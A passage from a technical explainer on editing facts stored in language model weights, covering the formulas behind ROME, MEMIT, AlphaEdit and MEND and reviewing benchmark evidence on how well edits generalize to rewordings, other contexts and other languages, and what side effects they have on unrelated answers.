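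$$\Delta = \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix returns $(3,1)$ for $(1,1)$, as intended. But it now returns $(1.4, 0)$ for the common key $(1,0)$ and $(1.6, 1)$ for the rare key $(0,1)$. The output for the key $(4,-1)$ is unchanged, because $0.4 \times 4 - 1.6 \times 1 = 0$.

If ROME used the identity matrix for $C$, both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ would shift by 1. Weighting each squared shift by how often its key occurs would give a total disturbance of $4 \times 1^2 + 1^2 = 5$. With the real $C$, the total is $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1.6^2 = 3.2$. ROME lowers the total by moving most of the disturbance onto the rare key.

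No choice of $C$ could remove the disturbance altogether. The edited key $(1,1)$ is the sum of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and matrix multiplication is linear, so if the output for $(1,1)$ changes by 2, the changes for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ must add up to 2.

The condition `if age <= 12` in the railway's source code leaves a passenger of thirteen unaffected, but a matrix has no conditions to limit an edit in this way. ROME's edit leaves the matrix's output for a key unchanged only if the key is perpendicular to $C^{-1}k_*$, and a real key of 6,400 numbers will almost never be exactly perpendicular. The outputs for most keys therefore shift a little. The model's answers may well stay the same, since a small shift need not change which word ranks highest, but the formula does not guarantee it.

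"Rare" here also means rare in Wikipedia. If people mostly use a model to write computer code, some of the keys they depend on may be rare in Wikipedia, and ROME's formula would then direct side effects towards those keys.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands together. It places the new keys side by side in a matrix $K_1$ and the new values in $V_1$. Instead of requiring an exact match, it adds up two kinds of error, on the new facts and on the old keys, and minimizes the sum. The solution is

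$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(K_1K_1^{\top} + \lambda C)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

$R$ contains the gaps between the wanted and present values, and $C$ is now the average of $kk^{\top}$ over the sampled keys. The scale of $C$ cancels out in ROME's formula but matters in MEMIT's, where the number $\lambda$ sets how much the old keys count. Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 15,000 for GPT-J. Raising it steadily improved specificity but lowered efficacy and generalization, and the overall score was best at around 10,000.

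An exact match is sometimes impossible. Suppose one batch of edits moves the Space Needle to Paris and gives it a new architect. In MEMIT's formula, the key depends only on the subject, so the two edits have the same key but different values. No matrix can return two values for one key, so MEMIT's solution is a compromise between them.

Keys that are similar but not identical also cause problems. In the two-number example, suppose an editor must raise the first output by 2 for the key $(1,1)$ and lower it by 2 for $(1, 0.9)$. An exact update exists, but its first row is $(-38, 40)$, so it would lower the first output for the common key $(1,0)$ by 38. Gupta and colleagues found a similar instability when they built EMMET, a version of ROME that handles batches. They had to add a small constant to one of the matrices it inverts, which makes the edits slightly less exact. With that change, EMMET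 performed much like MEMIT in batches of up to 10,000 facts.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, six of them in GPT-J. It first searches, at the highest of these layers, for a hidden state at the subject's last token that would make the model give the new answer. It then updates the layers in order, starting from the lowest. The first update is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and the target, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on, until the last is meant to close the rest. After each update, MEMIT recomputes the keys and the gap, because changing one layer alters the input to the layers above it.

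MEMIT spreads the change over several layers because several small changes should do less harm than one large change. In GPT-J, editing more layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity. Gupta and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the number of facts edited at once. For single edits to one layer of GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's overall score was 89.51, against 89.57 for a more stable variant of ROME. One layer was also enough for batches of about 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, 4,000 in GPT-J and 250 in Llama 2 7B. For larger batches, spreading the change over more layers helped in the two GPT models but not in Llama 2.

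The original tests inserted up to 10,000 false facts in one batch, and at that size MEMIT reached an efficacy of 98.9% and an overall score of 85.8 in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues also tried two tasks closer to real patching. They inserted the results of the November 2022 US elections, with 100% efficacy and 94% generalization. They also taught GPT-J which constellations 289 stars belong to, which raised its accuracy from 53% to 86%. GPT-J still got about one star in seven wrong after an edit meant to correct it.

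### AlphaEdit: keeping the change away from existing keys

In MEMIT, $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between preserving the outputs for existing keys and installing new facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this trade-off in *AlphaEdit* by restricting the weight change to directions that existing keys do not use.

They start with a matrix $K_0$ of keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. A standard decomposition of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a number (its eigenvalue) that measures how strongly the sampled keys use it. AlphaEdit keeps only the directions whose eigenvalue is practically zero, and builds from them a matrix $P$ that removes everything else from a vector. If the keys have no component in the remaining directions, then $PK_0 = 0$ and

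$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the edited matrix returns the same values as before for every sampled key, however large $\Delta$ is. AlphaEdit can then drop MEMIT's term for old keys and minimize

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

The second term keeps the change small. The third term protects earlier edits, whose keys are in $K_p$. $P$ only needs to be computed once per layer, and adding it to an existing editor takes one line of code.

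Fang and colleagues describe this as a proof that edits leave preserved knowledge unchanged. The algebra is correct but assumes that $PK_0$ is zero, and in practice it is only close to zero. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats any below 0.01 as zero. Gupta and colleagues point out that real samples always contain the 6,400 independent keys needed to make $KK^{\top}$ invertible for GPT-2 XL, which means it has no zero eigenvalues. AlphaEdit therefore works in directions where existing keys have only small components, so it protects even the sampled keys only approximately.

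The proof also covers only the sample. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) make this point in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, which repeats the original experiments. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, they measured an efficacy of 99.3%, close to the original 98.9%. But specificity fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, again close to the original result. AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT, for which Fang and colleagues measured 65.7% efficacy and 51.6% specificity under the same conditions. Still, a drop of 20 points on neighbouring subjects is hard to reconcile with the idea that other knowledge stays intact.

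### One objective behind all three

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit look like different inventions, but the step that changes the matrix is nearly the same in each. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write it as one objective with two weights:

$$\lambda_1\,\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\,\|\Delta K_0\|^2$$

The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the disturbance to old keys. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, give an equivalent formula for locate-and-edit methods in general. Only the ratio of the weights matters:

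- If $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, the new facts must fit exactly. This gives ROME for one fact and EMMET for a batch.
- If both weights are finite, the result is MEMIT's update for a single layer.
- If $\lambda_2$ grows without limit, the old keys must not move. This gives an update like AlphaEdit's, provided that some directions are free of old keys.

In real models, the old keys use every direction at least slightly, so letting $\lambda_2$ grow without limit would prevent any change to the weights. AlphaEdit can edit only because it first rounds the small eigenvalues down to zero.

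The two-number example shows the trade-offs. Both of its directions are in use, so the AlphaEdit row below uses a cut-off high enough to count the rare direction as empty. The row also leaves out the small penalty on the size of the change. Disturbance is again the sum of squared shifts, with the common key counted four times.

| Method | First output for $(1,1)$; target 3 | Shift of common key $(1,0)$ | Shift of rare key $(0,1)$ | Disturbance |
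|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit, ignoring frequency | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ROME | 3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| MEMIT, one layer, equal weights | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| AlphaEdit | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

With a single fact, MEMIT's update in one layer is a scaled-down version of ROME's, so it makes less of the intended change and disturbs less. Whether 2.11 is enough depends on whether the model then gives the new answer. AlphaEdit protects the common key completely and puts the whole shift on the rare one. Its total disturbance is higher than ROME's because ROME's update has the lowest total of any exact fit.

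In every row, the shifts of the two old keys add up to the shift of the edited key, so the three methods can only distribute the side effects differently or make a weaker edit. AlphaEdit's distribution is the best if the rare direction really is unused, but if the sample missed an important use of that direction, the full edit applies to that use.

### Editors that learn the weight change

In both MEND and KE, the editor developed by De Cao and colleagues, a second network computes the weight change. MEND starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use, which shows how to adjust each weight to make the new answer more likely. For one matrix and one token, this gradient is a column multiplied by a row, and the row is the vector that entered the matrix. A fine-tuning step therefore has the same form as a ROME update that ignores $C$. In MEND, Mitchell and colleagues train small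 networks to convert the column and row into a better pair. Working with the pair keeps this practical, since a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries but the pair has only 20,000. During training, MEND makes a practice edit and is penalized if the edited model gets a rephrased question wrong, and also if its predictions change on a randomly chosen, unrelated input. KE also uses the gradient to predict a rank-one change, but with a different kind of network.

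Trained editors such as KE and MEND also balance new facts against old behaviour, but they learn the balance from examples of the whole model's output, while ROME calculates it from the keys of one matrix. Once trained, KE and MEND take about a tenth of a second per edit, compared with two seconds for ROME, but training them takes hours or days. They are also trained for a particular set of weights, and *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) warns that MEND gradually loses its ability to edit as the model's weights change. A later editor of this kind, MALMEN, can change thousands of facts at once.

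Meng and colleagues compared the approaches on 7,500 CounterFact records, applying each edit to GPT-2 XL separately. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns, an average that falls sharply if any of them is low.

| Editor | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
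| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

By CounterFact's lenient pass rates, ROME has about the same efficacy as fine-tuning and MEND. Its lead comes from the other two columns, mostly from specificity, where it scores within three points of the unedited model.

MEND and KE were originally trained on general Wikipedia text, so Meng and colleagues also trained versions on CounterFact. MEND's generalization rose to 97.0%, but its specificity fell to 5.5%, probably because its training penalizes changes only on randomly drawn inputs. Like zsRE's unrelated questions, these inputs miss this kind of damage, so the network can learn to give the new answer for a whole class of subjects without much penalty. The Wikipedia-trained version of MEND already did this to some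 extent. After it changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also gave medicine as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan. After the same edit with ROME, the model still gave Millikan's field as astronomy, the same wrong answer as before the edit.

Fifteen volunteers also compared text from models edited with ROME with text from models fine-tuned under a limit on how much each weight could change. Across 50 inserted facts, they were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact. They also found it somewhat less fluent, a difference that had not shown up in the automatic fluency score.

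## Does the new fact appear when the question is asked in other words?

ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL passed CounterFact's paraphrase test 96.4% of the time, but the test is lenient, requiring only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. The average gap between the two probabilities is more informative. Meng and colleagues found that the new answer led by 97.9 percentage points on the prompts used for the edits and by 62.7 points on paraphrases, so the edits carried over to other wordings, but their effect was weaker.

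Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, also tested CounterFact paraphrases, but scored them by the share of the new answer's tokens that the model predicted correctly. ROME averaged 45.2% on Llama-2-7b-chat, 46.6% on Mistral-7b and 42.2% on Llama-3-8b. These figures aren't directly comparable with Meng and colleagues' 96.4%, because the models differ and Yang and colleagues used a corrected version of ROME. Newer models don't seem to explain the lower scores, because *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports paraphrase scores for ROME of 99.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and 95.1% on Mistral-7B, apparently using the lenient rule.

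CounterFact's paraphrases also come with distracting text, which makes them harder than plain rewordings. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) gives this as the reason most editors do badly on them. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are partly protected because they compute each edit with random text in front of the prompt.

### Correcting a model's real mistakes

Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether editing can correct a model's wrong answers. They built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 questions, drawn from three established question sets. One question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married (Horacio Coppola). They used GPT-4 to write a paraphrase of each question. They edited each model only on the questions it had answered incorrectly, between 10,213 and 12,715 per model, and made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

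Yang and colleagues compared six editors on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. ROME, MEMIT, MEND and a form of fine-tuning called FT-M change a model's existing weights, while GRACE and WISE leave those weights unchanged and add a separate memory for new facts. The edits succeeded about 96% of the time on the usual tests. When the edited models answered in the ordinary way and another language model judged the answers, the average success rate fell to 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat and was 38.9% across all three models.

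These averages understate how well weight editing worked because they include GRACE, which never reached 2%, and WISE, which never reached 22%. The four editors that change existing weights averaged about 56%. The best result was ROME's on Llama-3-8b, where it corrected 69.1% of the questions, and 57.0% when they were paraphrased. That is a substantial improvement for a quick edit, since the model had previously got all of these questions wrong. But nearly a third of the errors remained, too many for a programmer to release it as a software patch.

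To explain the gap between the two kinds of test, Yang and colleagues changed one condition at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test condition | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | FT-M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Put a short instruction before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| Stop feeding the model the correct earlier words | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
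| Have another model judge the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| Let the answer run to its natural end | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

The usual test repeats the exact prompt from the edit. For the first change, Yang and colleagues only added a line asking the model to answer the question. Each of these editors then scored five to seven points lower, although such instructions usually help an unedited model.

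The second change removes teacher forcing, the practice of feeding a model the correct earlier words of an answer during a test. Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, each part of the name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen is one token, and the edited model would begin its answer with "Albert". Under teacher forcing, the model gets the first token wrong, but the test then supplies "Wilhelm" and asks for the next token, then supplies "Wilhelm Conrad" and asks for the last. The model may get both right and score two out of three, even though a user would have read "Albert Einstein". Teacher forcing is useful in training, but nobody can supply the right answer in advance when the model is in use.

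The scoring rule matters in the same example, because a name with two of its three tokens correct earns partial credit under token-by-token scoring, but a judge would mark the whole name wrong.

The largest drop comes from the last change. The usual test cuts the model's answer off at the length of the correct one, so anything the model would have written next isn't scored. Without the added instruction, the effect was even larger, with ROME's score falling from 95.4% when the answer was cut off to 47.8% when it ran on. One model kept repeating Röntgen's name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly began with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

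Some of these failures are milder than others, because the judge was told to mark repeated answers as incorrect even though a reader could still find the right name in them. The table is a better guide to the size of each effect than to ROME's overall score, since ROME scored 69.1% on the full set of questions under what appear to be the same conditions as the last row. All these results are for single edits. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average fell to about 10%.

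### How a change of wording weakens an edit

ROME's key doesn't depend on any words after the subject. If a user writes "The Space Needle can be found in" instead of "The Space Needle is located in", the key stays the same, and the edited matrix returns the full new value. The edit can still fail at a later stage, because ROME chose the value for producing "Paris" after one prompt, and attention at the end of a different prompt may extract different information from it.

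Words placed before the subject do change the key, as in "In which city is the Space Needle?" The edited matrix then adds only part of the intended change. For a new key $k$, ROME's formula gives the share as

$$\text{share}(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $k_*$ is again the key used for the edit. In the earlier two-number example, with $k_* = (1,1)$, a new wording that shifts the key to $(0.5, 1)$ gets a share of 0.9. If it shifts the key to $(1, 0.5)$, the share is only 0.6. Both shifts are the same size, but the second is in the rare direction, to which ROME gives more weight in order to protect common keys. The protection therefore has a price if rewording tends to move keys in rare directions.

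An editing method that deliberately limits where its edits apply can also make them too narrow. Each edit in *ALOE* has a learned gate that lets the change through for some inputs and blocks it for others. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 839 edits, the gates' average opening was 0.860 for the original requests and 0.057 for rephrasings, so most rephrasings received almost none of the edit. ALOE's test scores reflect this, as at least 95.5% of the original requests gave the new answer but only 21.7 to 47.2% of rephrasings did.

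ROME tends to err in the other direction, by producing the new answer even when the question is about something else. Ye and colleagues asked edited models about a different property of the edited subject. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new answer was more likely than the correct one in 57.4% of cases after a ROME edit, compared with 2.2% before. This casts some doubt on high paraphrase scores, because a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris would pass any paraphrase test if it answered "Paris" to every question about the Space Needle.

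### Several new facts about one subject

An editor can't rely on this over-attachment when it has to change several facts about the same subject, because those facts share a key and one value has to produce all the new answers. MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, tries to find such a value by optimizing it for all of the subject's new facts together.

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that edited models usually give the new fact when prompted with the unfinished statements used in the edit, but do so much less often when asked a question. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the editing method MEMIT-Merge had an efficacy of 99.2% with statements such as "The CEO of Apple is". Efficacy fell to 75.5% when the researchers turned these into questions with an instruction to answer briefly, as a chatbot user might.

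They explain the drop by comparing two distances. The tolerance radius $R$ is the largest amount of random noise that they could add to the edited value while the model still reliably gave the new answer. The activation deviation $D$ is how far a change of wording moves the edit's contribution to the matrix's output:

$$D = \|\Delta\tilde{k} - \Delta k_o\|$$

Here $\Delta$ is the weight change, $k_o$ is the key from the original statement and $\tilde{k}$ is the key from the question. If $D$ is larger than $R$, they expect the edit to fail.

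For single edits, the radius $R$ averaged 92.9, which leaves a wide margin. For joint edits to one subject, $R$ averaged only 23.3, while $D$ averaged 26.1. The radius shrinks because each new fact pulls the value in a different direction. Liu and colleagues measured these pulls and found them nearly perpendicular, so few values satisfy all the new facts, and a small disturbance can spoil at least one answer. They attribute the wide margin for single edits to overfitting, meaning the model tends strongly to produce the new answer whenever the subject comes up. That agrees with Ye and colleagues' results.

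The deviation is large even though the keys barely change. Keys for the statement, question and instruction forms of a fact had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. Liu and colleagues attribute the deviation to $C^{-1}$, which magnifies differences in rare directions, as in the two-number example. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, reduced $D$ from 26.1 to 17.4.

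The comparison between $D$ and $R$ is only a rough one, because $R$ describes noise in random directions, whereas a change of wording pushes the output in a particular direction, to which the model may be more or less sensitive. The averages also don't determine the result for each question. MEMIT-Merge still answered three-quarters of the questions correctly with an average $D$ above the average $R$. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the identity matrix lowered $D$ only from 2.6 to 2.2, still above that model's radius of 1.7.

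Their remedy, RoSE, is therefore also meant to enlarge the radius. It replaces $C$ with the identity matrix and searches for a value that works across eight wordings of each fact.

| Model and editor | Instructed questions (%) | Paraphrases of them (%) | Unrelated facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no edit | 26.0 | 38.7 | 64.3 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
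| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no edit | 22.4 | 41.2 | 65.3 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.1 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| RoSE | 87.3 | 66.9 | 64.8 |

RoSE clearly helps, and dropping $C$ does little harm to unrelated facts, probably because keys for different subjects are already close to perpendicular. But the unedited models already score around 40% in the paraphrase column, so RoSE's gain there is about 25 points.

RoSE did worse on facts taken from long conversations between fictional characters. Its answers overlapped with the correct ones by 21.9% on Qwen and 24.5% on Llama, compared with 15.9% and 14.4% for MEMIT-Merge. RoSE also needs all the facts about a subject at once, so it doesn't suit a model that receives corrections one by one.

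### Text before the question

In a conversation, a question usually follows other text, which may lead the model to give the old answer. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this by placing one sentence before the edit prompt. They used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had the model generate up to 50 tokens. An edit counted as successful if the new answer appeared in the output and the old one did not. The examples below are for an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer.

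| Sentence before the prompt | Example | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.9 |
| Names the subject | Jordan is often called the greatest player ever | 86.4 |
| Names something related to the old answer | FIBA regulates international competitions | 72.7 |
| Names the old answer | He started playing basketball in high school | 46.4 |
| Names the new answer | Many athletes move from soccer to other sports | 93.6 |

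The 46.4% may overstate how often the model goes back to the old fact. A text that calls Jordan a soccer player who once played basketball would count as a failure, and a sentence about basketball makes such a text more likely. The 72.7% is harder to dismiss, since FIBA, the international basketball federation, doesn't directly reveal the old answer.

A control experiment confirms that the content of the sentence matters, not just its presence. When the sentence was in a user's chat message, with a shorter limit of 10 tokens, MEMIT succeeded 73.9% of the time after a sentence related to the old answer and 87.4% after a random one. Outside the chat format, the rates were 86.5% and 92.4%. Park and colleagues suspect that chat training makes models attend more to what users write.

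They also examined a model's layers after an edit that changed Tim Cook's company from Apple to Amazon. When a question about who develops the iPhone came before the prompt, "Apple" gradually re-emerged in the later layers. This is consistent with Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit overrides the old fact without removing it.

MEMIT's random openings start with words such as "The" or "Therefore" and have little to do with the fact. CoRE, Park and colleagues' editor, uses openings built from the subject and the old and new answers, and penalizes differences between the hidden states they produce. It raised success from 72.7% to 83.1% after a related sentence, and from 46.4% to 55.4% after one that named the old answer. Another editor, EMMET, reached 78.0% after a sentence that named the old answer, but the model's average score on five tests of general ability fell from 49.9% to 7.4%.

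Missing context can also keep an edited fact from appearing. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) deals with edits that insert a whole passage of text. A model edited this way may recall a fact when the earlier part of the passage comes before the question, but fail when asked only what Messi won in 2022.

### Questions in another language

Weight edits made in one language don't carry over reliably to others. In *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025), ROME edits made in English to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99.4% in English but averaged 56.6% across eleven other languages, from 48.7% in Thai to 63.3% in German.

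Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, used the share formula to measure how much of an English edit reaches the key for the same subject in another language. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share peaked at about 0.4 for German, near layer 12, but stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. The answers followed a similar pattern. After AlphaEdit changed CounterFact facts in English, the new answer was likelier than the old one in 97.0% of cases in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi and 54.1% in Urdu. The German result shows that a partial edit can be enough to pass a test this lenient.

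Verma and colleagues compared the change that an English edit makes to the matrix's output with the change that another language needs. Much of the needed change is perpendicular to the English one, so scaling up the English edit cannot supply it.

Even the modest scores in other languages may overstate the transfer. For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 false facts, mostly about Chinese subjects, and used MEMIT to insert 1,000 of them into Llama-3-8B. English edits scored 75.5% in English and 44.4% in Chinese, while Chinese edits scored 63.2% in Chinese and 19.6% in English. But another editor, PMET, scored 42 to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English whichever language the edits were in. A model that had learned none of the new facts would probably score about the same, since the measure gives credit for partly matching answers. If so, almost nothing carried over from one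 language to the other.

Hu and colleagues inserted different answers to the same question in Chinese and English, and the model gave each answer in the language it was inserted in. When they inserted the same facts in both languages together, MEMIT scored 63.2% in Chinese and 72.7% in English, about the same as with separate edits. But editing in both languages doubles the number of edits, and a model that serves users in twenty languages might need twenty edits to correct one fact.

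## Does an edit leave unrelated answers alone?

An edit that works for every wording of a question is still a bad patch if it changes the answers to other questions. The usual check is CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, and ROME does well on them. Meng and colleagues found that it scored 75.4% on GPT-2 XL, against 78.1% without an edit and 40.4% after fine-tuning. On GPT-J, it scored 78.9%, against 83.0% without an edit. With ten prompts per edit, these drops mean about one extra wrong answer for every four edits to GPT-2 XL, and two for every five edits to GPT-J.

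Fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move preserved GPT-J's neighbouring answers about as well as ROME did, at 78.6%. But it passed only 47.9% of the paraphrase tests, while ROME passed 99.1%.

The good scores are consistent with ROME's formula, since keys for different subjects overlap little. However, neighbourhood prompts don't mention the edited subject, so this test never uses the key that triggers the full change.

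### When the text mentions the edited subject

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, looked at what happens to unrelated answers when the text mentions the edited subject. In one example, they used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, to say that the Louvre is in Rome. Once a text had mentioned the Louvre, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", also became more likely. They call this the problem of "loud facts".

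The CounterFact+ benchmark tests whether an edit affects unrelated answers. It puts a sentence stating the edited fact before each neighbourhood prompt. For example, one edit changes the model's answer for the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model is then given a sentence stating that her mother tongue is English, followed by the prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is". It passes if it assigns French a higher probability than English.

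| Model and editor | Neighbourhood prompt alone (%) | After a sentence stating the edited fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 78 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning, limited | 71 | 38 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 83 | 63 |
| Fine-tuning, limited | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The edits cause only part of the drop, because the unedited models also do worse after the added sentence. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspect that models favour words that appeared recently in the prompt, and the added sentence contains the wrong answer. Compared with the unedited model on the same prompts, GPT-J edited with ROME scores 4 points lower without the added sentence and 30 points lower with it. For GPT-2 XL, the differences are 2 and 38 points.

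Limited fine-tuning does worst of the three editors on the original GPT-2 XL test but best on the harder one. Its edits fail on half of all paraphrases, which limits how much this result recommends it. An edit that has less effect on paraphrases is also likely to have less effect on unrelated prompts.

A chatbot writes something like the added sentence whenever it answers a question about the edited fact. If a user asks where the Space Needle is and the model replies "Paris", that reply is part of the text the model processes when answering the next question.

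### Why the new answer spreads

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, traced this problem to the attention layers, which ROME doesn't edit. They inserted one false fact at a time, from a set of 1,683, and ran two tests in which the text mentioned the edited subject. One was CounterFact+. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a model that has just read about the tower may also put the Pyramids in New York.

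The other test used questions about a different property of the edited subject, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower. GPT-4 filtered out questions whose answers the edit might reasonably change. For example, an edit that makes the German chemist Carl Bosch a Canadian citizen could reasonably change his birthplace but not his gender.

The table shows how often the right answer was more likely than the new one. The rows marked "with fix" use a remedy that Wang and colleagues propose.

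| Model and editor | Neighbour alone (%) | Neighbour after edited fact (%) | Other property of the subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B), no edit | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| ROME | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| ROME with fix | 80.9 | 49.4 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, no edit | 87.2 | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| ROME | 82.2 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| ROME with fix | 83.2 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, no edit | 80.6 | 58.3 | 83.8 |
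| ROME | 72.7 | 8.8 | 15.1 |
| ROME with fix | 74.0 | 35.0 | 34.9 |

Accuracy on other properties of the subject fell by more than half with every editor and model in the main experiments, which also covered MEMIT and a related editor, PMET. Accuracy on neighbours mentioned after the edited fact fell by more varied amounts. For Llama-3-8B, it fell by only 12 points with ROME but by 34 with MEMIT.

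The results in the last column are especially bad for ROME's design, because the new value is supposed to preserve everything else about the tower but evidently preserved little in GPT-J.

The explanation concerns the last step of recall, when attention picks the answer out of the model's description of the subject. Each attention head scores every earlier token, and the score sets how much information the head takes from that token. Wang and colleagues suggest that ROME, in searching for a value that produces "New York", finds a shortcut, a value that draws very high attention scores whatever the question is, so information from the rest of the text counts for less.

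They tested this in GPT-J in several ways. First, they copied the outputs of some components of the edited model into the unedited one. The full edit had lowered the probability of the right answer in the CounterFact+ test by 5.26 percentage points. Copying MLP outputs from six layers around the edit reproduced up to 4.59 points of that drop, as expected for an edit to an MLP layer. But copying attention outputs from six middle or upper layers reproduced up to 3.74 points, even though the edit had changed no weights there.

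They also found that the wrong answer was more probable when some attention head's score for the edited subject had risen more (correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 in the two tests). These correlations don't show that the raised scores caused the wrong answers, so they put the unedited model's attention scores back into ten consecutive layers of the edited model. This lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 54.0% in one test and 89.6% in the other, which is good evidence that the raised scores cause much of the damage.

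The fix adds a third term to the quantity that ROME minimizes when it searches for the new value:

$$\gamma \sum_{l} \sum_{h \in H_l} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(A_{l,h}\,\big\|\,A^{z}_{l,h}\big)$$

$A_{l,h}$ is the set of scores that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to earlier tokens in the unedited model, and $A^{z}_{l,h}$ is the set it gives with the trial vector $z$ in place. The term grows as the two sets of scores move apart, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. $H_l$ contains only the extreme heads, those whose score for the subject is now higher than any head in that layer gave it before the edit. Restraining every head worked less well, so some change in attention seems to be harmless or useful.

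This term uses only the prompt for the edit itself, so the improvement on other questions doesn't come from training on them. It weakens the edit only slightly. In GPT-J, generalization fell from 99.6% to 96.4%, and efficacy hardly changed. But the term recovered only about 60% of GPT-J's loss on neighbours when the edited fact came first, and less than a quarter of its loss on other properties of the subject.

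There may be a limit to how much any such remedy can recover. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT edits work through excessive attention. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true answers to 1,000 facts an average probability of 4.5%. After ROME edits, it gave the new, false answers an average of 86.6%.

Holmov and colleagues then searched for positions in the edited matrix that many edits depend on. Setting the weights at those positions to zero removed the excess attention in later layers and usually made the original answer the more likely one again. When they held those positions at zero during new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

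Their experiment shows that most edits need something at those positions, but not that they need all of the extra attention. Wang and colleagues' fix reduced the excess, and efficacy in GPT-J was still 99.8%, though by the lenient rule that compares only two answers. A successful edit probably needs strong attention to the subject when the question is about the edited property, but it's a problem that the attention stays strong when the question is about something else.

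The choice of editor also matters. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 single edits to facts about well-known subjects. Models still got 59.7% of the subject's other properties right after AlphaEdit, but only 22.0% after MEMIT. AlphaEdit's restriction to little-used directions seems to reduce errors even on questions about the edited subject, though it doesn't prevent them.

### Facts that look similar to the model

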